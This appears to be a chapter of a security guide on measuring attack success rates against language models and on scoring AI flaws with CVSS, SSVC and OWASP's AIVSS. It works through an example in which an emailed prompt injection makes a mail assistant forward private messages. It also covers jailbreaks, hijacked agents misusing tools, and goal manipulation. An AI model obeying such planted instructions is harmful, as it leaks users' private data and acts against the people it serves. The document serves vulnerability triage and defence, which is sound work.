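| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported rate | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
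| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The formula for estimating success over repeated attempts from a single-attempt rate is nearly right for 10 attempts but gives much too high a figure for 100 or more. The likely reason is that cases differ in difficulty. Attacks on the easy cases succeed within a few tries, and most later attempts are spent on cases where attacks hardly ever succeed. A triage team that has only a single-attempt rate can use the formula for a handful of retries, but not for hundreds. If the success rate barely rises between 100 and 200 attempts, the remaining cases deserve a closer look, because whatever protects them may be worth copying.

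More recent rates are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5, released by Anthropic in July 2026, had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It gives separate results for coding, computer use and browsing.

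The 33.6% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 come from different Gray Swan benchmarks, so they don't show that the risk fell by a factor of 17. The contents page of the Opus 4.5 card lists a test of "agent red teaming" for tool use, while the later rates come from a benchmark dedicated to indirect prompt injection. Anthropic also noted in June 2026 that it had assessed a smaller model, Sonnet 5, partly on a new benchmark. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is better evidence of progress because both rates come from the same test with the same number of attempts.

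A reported rate of zero can also mislead. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent would meet, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would produce no successes at least one time in 20. At a rate of 2.3%, an attacker who reached 1,000 users could expect about 23 successes. The scenarios also aren't a random sample of future attacks, because attackers will look for whatever the testers left out. In CAISI's tests, finding such attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

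### Why one field gave up average accuracy

Researchers who study membership inference had a similar problem with their standard measure, and they largely agreed on a replacement. For years, most of them reported balanced accuracy, which is how often an attack correctly identifies whether a record was in the training data when it is tested on equal numbers of records from inside and outside that data. Random guessing scores 50%.

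*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows the problem with balanced accuracy by comparing two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%. Attack B is useless because its guesses are barely better than chance, but Attack A completely exposes one person in a thousand.

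The same thing happened with a real attack. A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on, so the simplest method labels a record as a member of the training data whenever the model's error on it is small. On a model trained to classify small photographs, this method had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, which looks like a moderate threat to privacy. Carlini and colleagues then examined the 1% of photographs that the method was most confident were members, and it was right about only 48% of them, slightly worse than tossing a coin. It was always right about the 1% it was most confident were not members, but showing that a photograph was not in the training data rarely harms anyone.

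"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" proposed measuring an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of training-set members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. The tester sets the attack's threshold so that it mislabels only 0.1% of non-members, or even 0.001%, and then counts how many members it still finds.

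The new measure changed the ranking of existing attacks. These results for the photographs cover the simple method published by Yeom and others, an attack by Song and Mittal, one by Long and others, and LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues developed.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and others | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% |
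| Long and others | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Long and others makes confident guesses about a few unusual records and leaves the rest alone, as a real attacker might. Its average accuracy was therefore only 53.5%, barely better than guessing, and anyone judging it by that figure would have dismissed it.

LiRA also treats each record individually. The attacker trains many imitation models, half with the record and half without it, and measures each model's confidence on that record. If the target model's confidence is closer to that of the models trained with the record, the attacker concludes that the record was in the target's training data. This corrects for records that are easy even for models that weren't trained on them. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 imitation models for the photographs, at about six minutes each, which took roughly a day of computing.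 The attacker also needs data similar to the target's to train the imitation models, and a target that reports its confidence.

False positives matter so much because they can outnumber correct identifications. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in a hospital's training data, and LiRA works as well on them as it did on the photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker would correctly identify 84 patients and wrongly name 99 other people, so more than half the names would be wrong. At 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of members, so the attacker would name 22 patients correctly and about one person wrongly. The second list would be far more dangerous despite being shorter, because almost every name on it would be correct.

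The measure has become standard. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses it as its main metric and describes an older attack that looks competitive on average but fails when false positives must be rare. *LeakBoost* (2026) still reports an average over all thresholds, but only for comparison with earlier work.

A low overall false-positive rate can hide much higher rates for some groups, because it is an average over many people. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports that the rate for some groups of records was up to several thousand times higher than for the dataset as a whole. An attack with an overall rate of 0.001% could therefore be wrong about several per cent of the records in such a group that were not used for training. Someone who relies on the attack to prove that a company trained on a particular record could easily be mistaken. For triage, the attack still poses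 a real risk to the people in the training data if it reliably identifies even a few of them.

Jailbreak researchers have not agreed on a similar change. It may be harder for them because people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, while whether a record was in the training data is a matter of fact.

### What a report has to state with its rate

Suppose a researcher tells the maker of the mail assistant that an injection has a "60% success rate". The team can't do much with this. It could use a report like the following, even though the rate in it is far lower:

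> An outsider who could only send email tried to make the assistant forward a private message to an outside address. The assistant had its standard filters on. I sent ten emails to each of 20 test accounts. The assistant forwarded a message after 12 of the 200 emails, and at least once from 9 of the 20 accounts. I confirmed each case in the log of sent mail.

Researchers should first report the number of attempts behind a success rate. The same attack can succeed 6% of the time per email and 45% per account, and the first rate describes an attacker who gets one try while the second describes one who can send many emails. The number of attempts can also determine whether an attack meets a fixed threshold, such as the 50% that OpenAI applies to some reports. An attack that works 7% of the time falls far short of 50% on one attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts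 is above 50% if the attempts are independent. Researchers should also report how many wordings failed before one worked, since those failures are part of the attacker's effort.

Access covers what the attacker could see and change while preparing the attack and while carrying it out. If the researcher refined the email on a private copy of the assistant, they should disclose that in the report, because an attacker without a copy may succeed far less often.

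Researchers should report who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded, and how often a person checked. For the mail assistant, a log entry is enough to show whether the attack succeeded. For a jailbreak, the team needs the definition of success, some of the responses, and the judge's error rates on this model's responses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They add that others usually can't correct a faulty rate unless the researcher kept detailed records of every attempt.

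Attack success rates can depend heavily on which defences were switched on. For Opus 4.6, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's card states which of the two it used in each test. A rate measured without a product's filters, approval steps and limits on sending shows how often attacks would succeed if those defences failed, so the team should not record it as the product's rate.

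Finally, researchers have to report what harm the attack achieved. When an attack has several possible results, each one needs its own rate, as in CAISI's five tasks.

A researcher who only wants to show that a flaw exists doesn't need a success rate. One confirmed leak of a private message proves that the assistant can leak, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of testing from their criticism. The team can start investigating from that one case and measure for itself how often the attack works on the current product.

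## Applying the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to AI attacks

Once the team has confirmed that the mail assistant can leak a private message, it has to decide how serious the leak is. Many security teams would start with CVSS, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, owns. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), anyone who publishes a score must also publish its vector, a line of abbreviations that records the judgements behind the number.

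The current version of CVSS is 4.0, but the calculations below use version 3.1. That version was still the most common when *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested CVSS and three other systems on attacks against language models.

### How the score works

An analyst makes eight judgements about a flaw, and each answer has a fixed weight.

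| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.50 if the scope changes) |
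| User interaction (UI) | Whether anyone besides the attacker must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches beyond the vulnerable component | Unchanged or changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | How much data leaks, how much data the attacker can alter, and how much service is lost | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 for each |

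The first four metrics measure how easy the flaw is to exploit:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The three kinds of damage combine into one number:

damage = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If the scope is unchanged, the rest of the calculation is simple:

impact = 6.42 × damage

score = impact + exploitability

A changed scope usually raises the score:

impact = 7.52 × (damage − 0.029) − 3.25 × (damage − 0.02)^15

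score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

The analyst caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", those from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and those from 9.0 to 10 are "critical".

### Two scores for the mail assistant

Two competent analysts could score the mail assistant's leak differently. The stricter one writes the vector AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N, which gives an exploitability of 3.89 and an impact of 4.72. Multiplying their sum by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to a score of 9.3. The more lenient analyst writes AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N, which gives an exploitability of 1.62 and an impact of 3.60, for a score of 5.3.

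The analysts agree that the attacker works over the network, needs no privileges, causes a serious leak and doesn't interrupt the service. They disagree about the other four metrics. Starting from the lenient vector and changing one judgement at a time shows how the gap between their scores builds up.

| Judgement changed | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the lenient vector) | 5.3 |
| Complexity from high to low | 6.5 |
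| User interaction from required to none | 7.5 |
| Scope from unchanged to changed | 8.6 |
| Integrity damage from none to low | 9.3 |

The lenient analyst can rate the attack's complexity "high". CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733* reproduces the wording for that rating, which applies when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. Here, the attacker can't control whether the assistant opens the email or whether the model obeys it. The stricter analyst can rate the complexity "low", which *CVSS course* says applies when an attacker "can expect repeatable success". One email with a 6% chance of success hardly meets that description, but an attacker who can keep sending emails, and who has rehearsed on a private copy of the assistant, comes much closer.

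User interaction is "required" when a human other than the attacker has to participate. Taken literally, that definition covers this attack, because the user has to ask for a summary. However, users of a mail assistant ask for summaries every day. They don't click a link, open an attachment or approve anything the attacker sent, and a warning to be careful wouldn't help them. The stricter analyst therefore treats the request as part of the product's normal operation.

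Whether the scope changes depends on where the analyst draws the boundary around the vulnerable component. The scope is unchanged if the assistant and the mailbox belong to one system under one set of permissions, but it changes if the assistant is a separate component that exposes data held by the mail server. A stricter analyst also counts the unauthorised email sent in the user's name as a small loss of integrity, while a more lenient one counts only the leak.

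FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 says analysts should assume the configuration an attack needs, provided it is reasonable. The company therefore can't lower the score just because some customers have stopped the assistant from sending email unasked. It could object if the attack worked only after a customer had switched off security features.

The gap between 5.3 and 9.3 matters in practice because many bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, base the payment on the severity level. Barlow (2026) explains this in *Beyond CVSS* for the bounty company Intigriti. Microsoft scored EchoLeak, a real flaw of this kind in its Copilot assistant, at 9.3, but a score of 5.3 would also have been arithmetically correct. A team comparing two AI flaws should therefore compare the vectors before the scores.

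### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 gives analysts finer choices on the metrics they disagree about here. It adds an attack requirements metric for conditions that must hold in the target system, and reserves attack complexity for the effort of getting past defences. Analysts could score the need for the assistant to open the email under attack requirements, while a filter that blocks most injections would count towards attack complexity.

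User interaction can now be none, passive or active. Asking for a summary fits "passive", and approving a suspicious message would be "active". Analysts no longer rate scope, which Rapid7 (2023) describes as often criticised and misused, but rate the damage to the vulnerable system and to any subsequent systems separately. This makes their reasoning easier to follow, although they still have to decide whether the mailbox is part of the assistant.

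*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also lists new labels that show which information went into a score. CVSS-B is the base score alone, CVSS-BT adds threat information, CVSS-BE adds information about the user's environment, and CVSS-BTE includes all three. According to the security company Tarlogic, the new version has several metrics for human safety and a set of supplementary metrics that don't change the score. None of these changes lets the analyst enter an attack success rate.

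### A mail filter and an algorithm

Security organisations were already trying to fit machine learning into these procedures in March 2020. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records a flaw in Proofpoint Email Protection, a product that filters malicious email. Proofpoint put its filter's scores in email headers. An attacker could collect those scores and use them to train a copy of the filter's model, known as a substitute model. The attacker could then study the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter would rate favourably.

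INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists the flaw's score as 3.7 ("low") under version 3 and 4.3 ("medium") under the older version 2. Secualive's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives the vector behind the 3.7, which has a low loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. The analyst thus counted what the attacker learned about the filter, but not the malicious email that the filter then let through.

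That is defensible because a recipient still has to fall for the email, but customers buy the product to stop such emails. The score would rise to 4.8 if the filter's wrong decisions were counted as a low loss of integrity, and to 6.5 if they were counted as a high loss. The record also classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Comparison", a category of ordinary software weakness that doesn't indicate that someone can copy the model.

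Eleven days before that record appeared, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, published a note on a much broader problem, VU#425163. The note covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker who can influence the inputs such a network classifies can make it give a wrong answer they have chosen. In known cases, this took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing.

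CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, and protecting the model with other defences. It notified no vendors because the flaw was in the algorithm rather than in any vendor's product. The note's CVSS fields are blank, so the base score appears as 0.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) filled in those fields as a thought experiment in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. Three of the four researchers had also written the note. In a plausible case, an attacker could work remotely, automate the attack, and need neither an account nor a user's help. Misleading the model could also change the behaviour of a car that relied on it, so they marked the scope as changed. They rated the loss of integrity as high, and they rated the loss of availability as high because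 the car might crash. Even with no loss of confidentiality, the score was 10.0.

They called this "probably not a reasonable CVSS score". CVSS analysts are supposed to assume the reasonable worst case, but that is hard to identify when the same algorithm can sort holiday photographs or steer a car. Scoring a particular trained model didn't help much. Spring and colleagues considered a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely available person detectors, and concluded that worst-case reasoning would probably push most flaws in trained models above 9.0, in the critical range. A team can't use the score to choose between models if nearly all of them have a critical flaw.

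CERT/CC's staff disagreed about whether VU#425163 should have a CVE identifier. The rules of the time favoured assigning one, but several analysts preferred to treat the problem as a category of weakness, since nobody owns gradient descent and many models never receive input from an attacker. They also knew that many organisations require staff to promptly fix any flaw that has an identifier, and this one had no fix.

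A public list of such categories, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), now has an entry for prompt injection. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows 29 catalogued vulnerabilities that refer to it. This arrangement is sensible, since the category describes the general problem and an identifier goes to a particular product in which the problem causes harm.

### A decision instead of a number

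Spring and colleagues suggested that Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Spring had helped to develop, would be easier to adapt to machine learning. An analyst using SSVC follows a decision tree and ends with an action. The tree for suppliers, the companies that have to write the fix, has four branching points:

- Exploitation: is there no known exploit, a proof of concept, or active use by attackers?
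- Utility: can the attacker automate the attack, and how much does each target yield? The two answers combine into "laborious", "efficient" or "super effective".
- Technical impact: does the attacker gain partial or total control?
- Public safety impact: is it minimal or significant?

The supplier then defers the fix, schedules it, releases it outside the normal cycle, or starts on it immediately. Organisations that install fixes use another decision tree, which also covers how exposed their systems are.

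For the mail assistant, a team might answer that a proof of concept exists, the attacker can automate the emails, each success opens only one mailbox, the attacker gains partial control, and public safety is hardly affected. In the ratings by Mansour Bahar and Wazan, that combination leads to "scheduled". A team that considers the mailboxes valuable targets, and gives the higher rating to both the attacker's control and the effect on public safety, would reach "immediate". SSVC therefore leaves room for disagreement too, but the analysts would be arguing about what an attacker gains and whether anyone is attacking. Those questions matter more for deciding when to fix a flaw than where one component ends and another begins.

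### Fifty-six attacks under four systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, and scored them with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD, which Microsoft developed, averages five ratings out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating combines likelihood with impact. It has 16 factors, including damage to reputation and violations of privacy, but the researchers left out loss of accountability and used the other 15.

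Many factors barely varied across the 56 attacks. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of them. Mansour Bahar and Wazan counted 53 attacks with a proof of concept, though their printed ratings show 52, with three more in active use and one with no exploit. Most DREAD damage ratings were between 7 and 9. Among the CVSS metrics, attack complexity varied most within each type of attack. The researchers conclude that the existing systems cannot distinguish adequately between attacks on language models.

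The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers took their attacks from papers, and a paper that introduces an attack normally demonstrates it, so nearly every attack would have a proof of concept. An answer that is the same for every attack can also still be correct. If customers reach almost all language models over the internet, "network" is the correct attack vector, even though it doesn't help to rank the attacks. A better test would have compared the scores with an outside measure, such as which attacks criminals later used.

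The overall CVSS scores did vary. For example, an early indirect prompt injection scored 5.9 and a later, automated one scored 9.3. Their vectors differ only in complexity, user interaction and scope, which are three of the four judgements on which the mail assistant's analysts disagreed. CVSS can give similar attacks very different scores, but much of the difference may come from how the analyst reads the definitions.

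SSVC did worse at ranking. 47 of the 56 attacks were rated "immediate", so a team that received all 56 would still not know where to begin. Some of the ratings are hard to accept, such as the "total" technical impact and "significant" effect on public safety given to six of the eight membership inference attacks, which normally reveal only whether a record was in the training data. With more careful ratings, the decision tree might have spread the attacks across more of its four outcomes.

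### Three language models as analysts

The doubtful ratings came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI. Each model scored every attack, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the results after checking the reasoning. They chose this method because manual scoring would have taken experts months or longer.

The researchers caught errors when they checked the ratings. Llama at first marked user interaction as "required" for black-box jailbreaks because the attacker interacts with the model, but the metric excludes the attacker. GPT-4o at first rated white-box jailbreaks as affecting only confidentiality, and changed its answer after the researchers asked a leading question about integrity. It also once gave two attacks identical scores, and the researchers asked for different ones. This is a serious problem in a study of how much scores vary, because the request created some of the variation.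 Averaging has the opposite effect, because it pulls unusual ratings towards the middle.

Some of the CVSS and OWASP ratings still contradict each other. PAIR, a program that writes jailbreaks automatically, has a low impact on confidentiality and a high impact on integrity in the CVSS ratings. In the OWASP ratings, the same attack scores 8 out of 10 for confidentiality and 1 for integrity. The two systems define their scales differently, but not differently enough to explain why the main harm changes from integrity to confidentiality.

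To validate the method, the researchers had the models score nine older software flaws that already had official ratings. The models matched the whole CVSS vector for seven of the nine, but the whole set of SSVC answers for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute some differences to attackers having stopped using certain flaws over time. The models may also have done better on CVSS because they had seen the vectors, which had been public for years, during training. If so, the test would be weak evidence of how well the models score a new attack.

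The printed results also include four CVSS scores that do not match their vectors. One of these four attacks has the same vector as the Proofpoint flaw but a score of 5.4 instead of 3.7. The study is useful for showing how ambiguous the definitions become when applied to language models, but its ranking of the 56 attacks is not reliable.

### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no metric for the probability of success. Attack complexity comes closest, but it has only two values, so a jailbreak that works once in 20 attempts and one that works once in 2,000 could get the same score. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding success rates, but admit they are hard to measure.

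CVSS has no metric for whether an attack needs white-box access. "Privileges required" refers to rights on the target system, and someone who downloads an open-weight model needs none. If the weights are secret, an analyst can rate the complexity as high, but this lowers the score by much less than half. In the 56-attack study, white-box jailbreaks averaged 7.7 and black-box jailbreaks 7.0, even though more people can carry out black-box attacks. Correcting the four wrong scores widens the gap to 7.8 against 6.5. The models that scored the attacks gave the white-box ones higher ratings for complexity, but they also gave all eight a changed scope and a high loss of integrity, which few of the black-box attacks received. An attacker's knowledge of the weights doesn't make the resulting text more harmful, so the gap probably reflects inconsistent scoring as well as the missing metric.

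Finally, some harms do not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Barlow points out that an AI agent can produce harmful output while remaining technically secure. If a jailbroken chatbot explains how to make a weapon, no private data has leaked, no record has changed and the service still works. A strict analyst would rate all three impacts "none", giving a CVSS score of 0. Analysts can avoid this by calling the answer a loss of integrity, but then a dangerous answer and a rude one may receive the same rating. AIVSS adds points for what an AI agent can do.

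Defenders of CVSS reply that its base score measures severity, not risk. Severity is how bad a flaw is in general, while risk also depends on who is likely to attack and what a particular organisation would lose. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published by the CVSS SIG, which maintains the system, describes base scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity" and strongly recommends adding threat and environmental information. Spring and colleagues also note that nobody is supposed to set priorities by the base score alone. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) similarly recommends adding data on exploitation, exposure and business impact for software in general.

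The distinction between severity and risk explains how a flaw can score 9.3 without leading to an attack. It also partly explains why the score leaves out an attack's success rate, which can depend on the customer's own filters and settings. But the base score already includes how easy a flaw is to exploit, so reliability isn't wholly a matter of risk. The distinction also doesn't justify a score of 0 for harmful output, because the danger of what a chatbot tells people is a matter of severity, and adding information about threats would not correct the score.

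### Guidance on AI in 2026

The CVE Program has been working out which AI flaws should receive identifiers, a step that comes before scoring. Its AI working group has drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. According to CVE Board minutes, the playbook covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads saved models, and the group finds that most problems are in the applications around models. The group's early view, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, was that a prompt injection that only gets past a detector should generally not receive an identifier, while one that exposes personal data can. The mail assistant's leak would qualify under that rule, but a report that the model had merely obeyed a planted sentence might not.

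Much of the newer activity concerns AI as a source of vulnerability reports. Participants at a July conference described sharply higher workloads (CVE Program, *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026*, 2026). In a pilot for frontier AI researchers, the CVE Program advises against assigning an identifier to a flaw that lacks meaningful security relevance in real installations. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise its vulnerability database for AI-powered research (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

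These efforts may reduce the number of weak reports, but they don't settle whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. A company can decide such questions for its own products and write down the answers, with a few example vectors, before the next report arrives. Its scores would then be consistent with one another, even if another company scored the same flaw differently.

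## Scoring systems built for AI agents

CVSS records how an attacker reaches a flaw and what damage follows, but it has no field for what an AI agent can do on its own once an attacker has misled it. *CORTEX* (2025), an academic proposal for scoring the risk of AI systems, lists the lack of AI-specific adjustments among the drawbacks of CVSS. AIVSS is meant to add such an adjustment for agents. Its latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026) dates to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

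OWASP explains the idea with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input. A flaw that allows this might score 8.0 under CVSS in a tool that only displays reports. OWASP considers the same flaw critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

### The formula

An analyst first gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 base score, then rates the agent on ten factors. OWASP tells analysts not to use scores from version 3.1, so neither the 5.3 nor the 9.3 for the mail assistant could go into the formula.

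| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only where little is at stake | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes, within a narrow approved list | Broad, powerful access, for example to databases |
| Natural language | Takes structured inputs only | Uses language to look things up | Language directs its plans and actions |
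| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Engineers can trace every decision | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within one session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | A few limited changes of role | Takes on roles freely |
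| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes |

The sum of the ten ratings determines how much of the gap between the base score and 10 the agent fills:

uplift = (10 − base) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

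score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Analysts start with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00. They can lower the mitigation factor only if they can show that the defences work.

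In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent that anyone on the internet can reach. The agent has access to internal code-generation tools and uses them to infect the company's systems. The base score is 9.4. The agent gets 0.5 for persistence and for self-modification and 1 for everything else, which adds up to 9.0:

uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

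score = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 = 9.92, reported as 9.9

### Testing the formula on its own examples

OWASP works through ten examples, one for each of its main categories of agent risk. In all ten, it assumes that a proof of concept exists and that there is no effective mitigation.

| Example | CVSS base | Sum of factors | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent that directs other agents | 9.4 (critical) | 9.5 | 10.0 (critical) |
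| Tool misuse | 9.4 (critical) | 9.0 | 9.9 (critical) |
| A malicious software library | 9.3 (critical) | 6.5 | 9.7 (critical) |
| Administrator credentials left over from an earlier session | 8.7 (high) | 8.0 | 9.7 (critical) |
| An error that spreads from agent to agent | 7.1 (high) | 8.0 | 9.4 (critical) |
| A deepfake used to extort a chief executive | 7.4 (high) | 7.5 | 9.3 (critical) |
| A water treatment agent fed false data | 6.9 (medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (critical) |
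| A poisoned document database | 5.8 (medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (high) |
| Missing activity logs | 5.3 (medium) | 6.5 | 8.3 (high) |
| Gradual manipulation of an assistant's goal | 2.1 (low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (high) |

The CVSS scores for the ten examples cover all four severity bands, from low to critical. The AIVSS scores cover only two, and seven of the examples are critical. Some of these increases are easy to defend, such as the one for the water treatment example, where the agent shuts off a city's supply. Hardly anyone would call that a medium problem. But the new scores would do little to help a triage team choose among the seven critical flaws.

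OWASP says the uplift can significantly change the order of findings, but only one pair changes places in its own examples. The spreading error overtakes the deepfake, by 9.4 to 9.3, and both are rated critical.

This is because the score before mitigation is a weighted average of the CVSS base score and 10, and the weight on 10 increases with the factor ratings. For the agent in the tool misuse example, the base score has a weight of only about 13%, so a nearly harmless flaw with a base score of 2.0 would get 9.0, which is critical. If a company receives several reports about one agent and gives each the same factor ratings, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS, but with smaller gaps between the scores. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing agents than for sorting reports about one agent.

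All ten factors also have equal weight. For each category of risk, OWASP lists the factors that matter most, such as persistence, context and opacity for attacks on an agent's memory, but the formula doesn't use this list. Opacity gets a 1 in all ten examples and autonomy gets a 1 in nine. These ratings may be accurate, but they raise the scores without helping to distinguish the examples.

Persistence shows what equal weights cost. Raising it from 0 to 1, with a proof of concept and no mitigation, adds 0.49 points at a base score of 5.0:

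(10 − 5.0) × 0.10 × 0.97 = 0.49

At a base score of 9.4, the same change adds 0.06 points, which can disappear in rounding. The step that matters most, from memory within a session to memory across sessions, adds only half of these amounts, because an agent that forgets everything at the end of each session already gets 0.5 for persistence. In the estimates for the mail assistant, an instruction stored in memory could cause anything from no extra harm to a hundred times as much, a range AIVSS can't represent.

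A flaw at 9.4 is already critical, so extra points don't help a team that only wants to know whether to act quickly. They are more useful when the team has several critical flaws and one of them is being used to plant instructions that someone will have to find and delete.

The factor ratings are more useful than the total when a team is deciding what to fix. When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent, for example by limiting its memory, tools or autonomy, rather than concentrate on patching the flaw. In one of its examples, the gradual manipulation of an assistant's goal, the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. That agent already has a 0 for tools, so restricting them would not lower the score. Removing its memory would lower the score to 6.3, and also requiring a person to approve every action would lower it to 5.9. Much of the remaining uplift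 comes from natural language, non-determinism and opacity, which are hard to remove from any agent built on a language model.

### Mitigation can push a score below its floor

The last step of the calculation, which accounts for mitigation, can lower the final score below the CVSS base score, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". In the tool misuse example, strong mitigation would reduce the score from 9.9 to 6.6, well below the base score of 9.4. Because the score before mitigation can't exceed 10, a flaw with strong mitigation can't score above 6.7, in the upper part of the medium band, and a flaw with partial mitigation can't be rated critical.

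A large reduction is reasonable if a defence stops the attack. But one judgement, often made by the company that built the defence, can move a flaw down two bands. Adaptive attackers have shown that designers of published defences were often too confident. OWASP requires strong mitigation to be validated and consistently enforceable, but a company that tests its defence only against old attacks could believe it has met that standard.

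It can also be unclear where a defence belongs in the formula. Suppose the mail assistant's leak has a CVSS 4.0 base score of 7.0 and the assistant's factors add up to 5.0, including a 1 for autonomy because it sends email without asking. With a proof of concept and no mitigation, the score is 8.5. The company then requires the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address.

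- An analyst who treats the approval step as a limit on autonomy lowers that factor to 0.5, and the score becomes 8.3.
- An analyst who treats it as strong mitigation leaves the factors alone, and the score becomes 5.7.
- An analyst who counts it in both places gets 5.6.

The defence is the same in all three cases, but the first analyst rates the leak high and the other two rate it medium. A similar overlap can raise scores. OWASP tells analysts to include the systems an agent can reach through its tools when they rate damage under CVSS 4.0, and the same tools count again among the ten factors. In the tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS damage ratings and contributes to the ratings for tools and for working with other agents.

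### Published attacks and attacks in use

The threat multiplier gives a flaw with a published demonstration almost the same score as one that criminals are exploiting. With a base score of 5.0, factors that add up to 7.5 and no mitigation, a flaw scores 6.9 while it is theoretical, 8.6 once a proof of concept exists and 8.8 when attackers start using it. In the tool misuse example, the score is 9.9 whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw.

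OWASP chose these values because it considers the difference between a proof of concept and an active attack negligible for agents. Many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so an attacker can often reuse a demonstration without adapting any code. Attackers can also have AI agents turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. The BeyondTrust flaw shows how short the delay before an attack can be, even in ordinary software.

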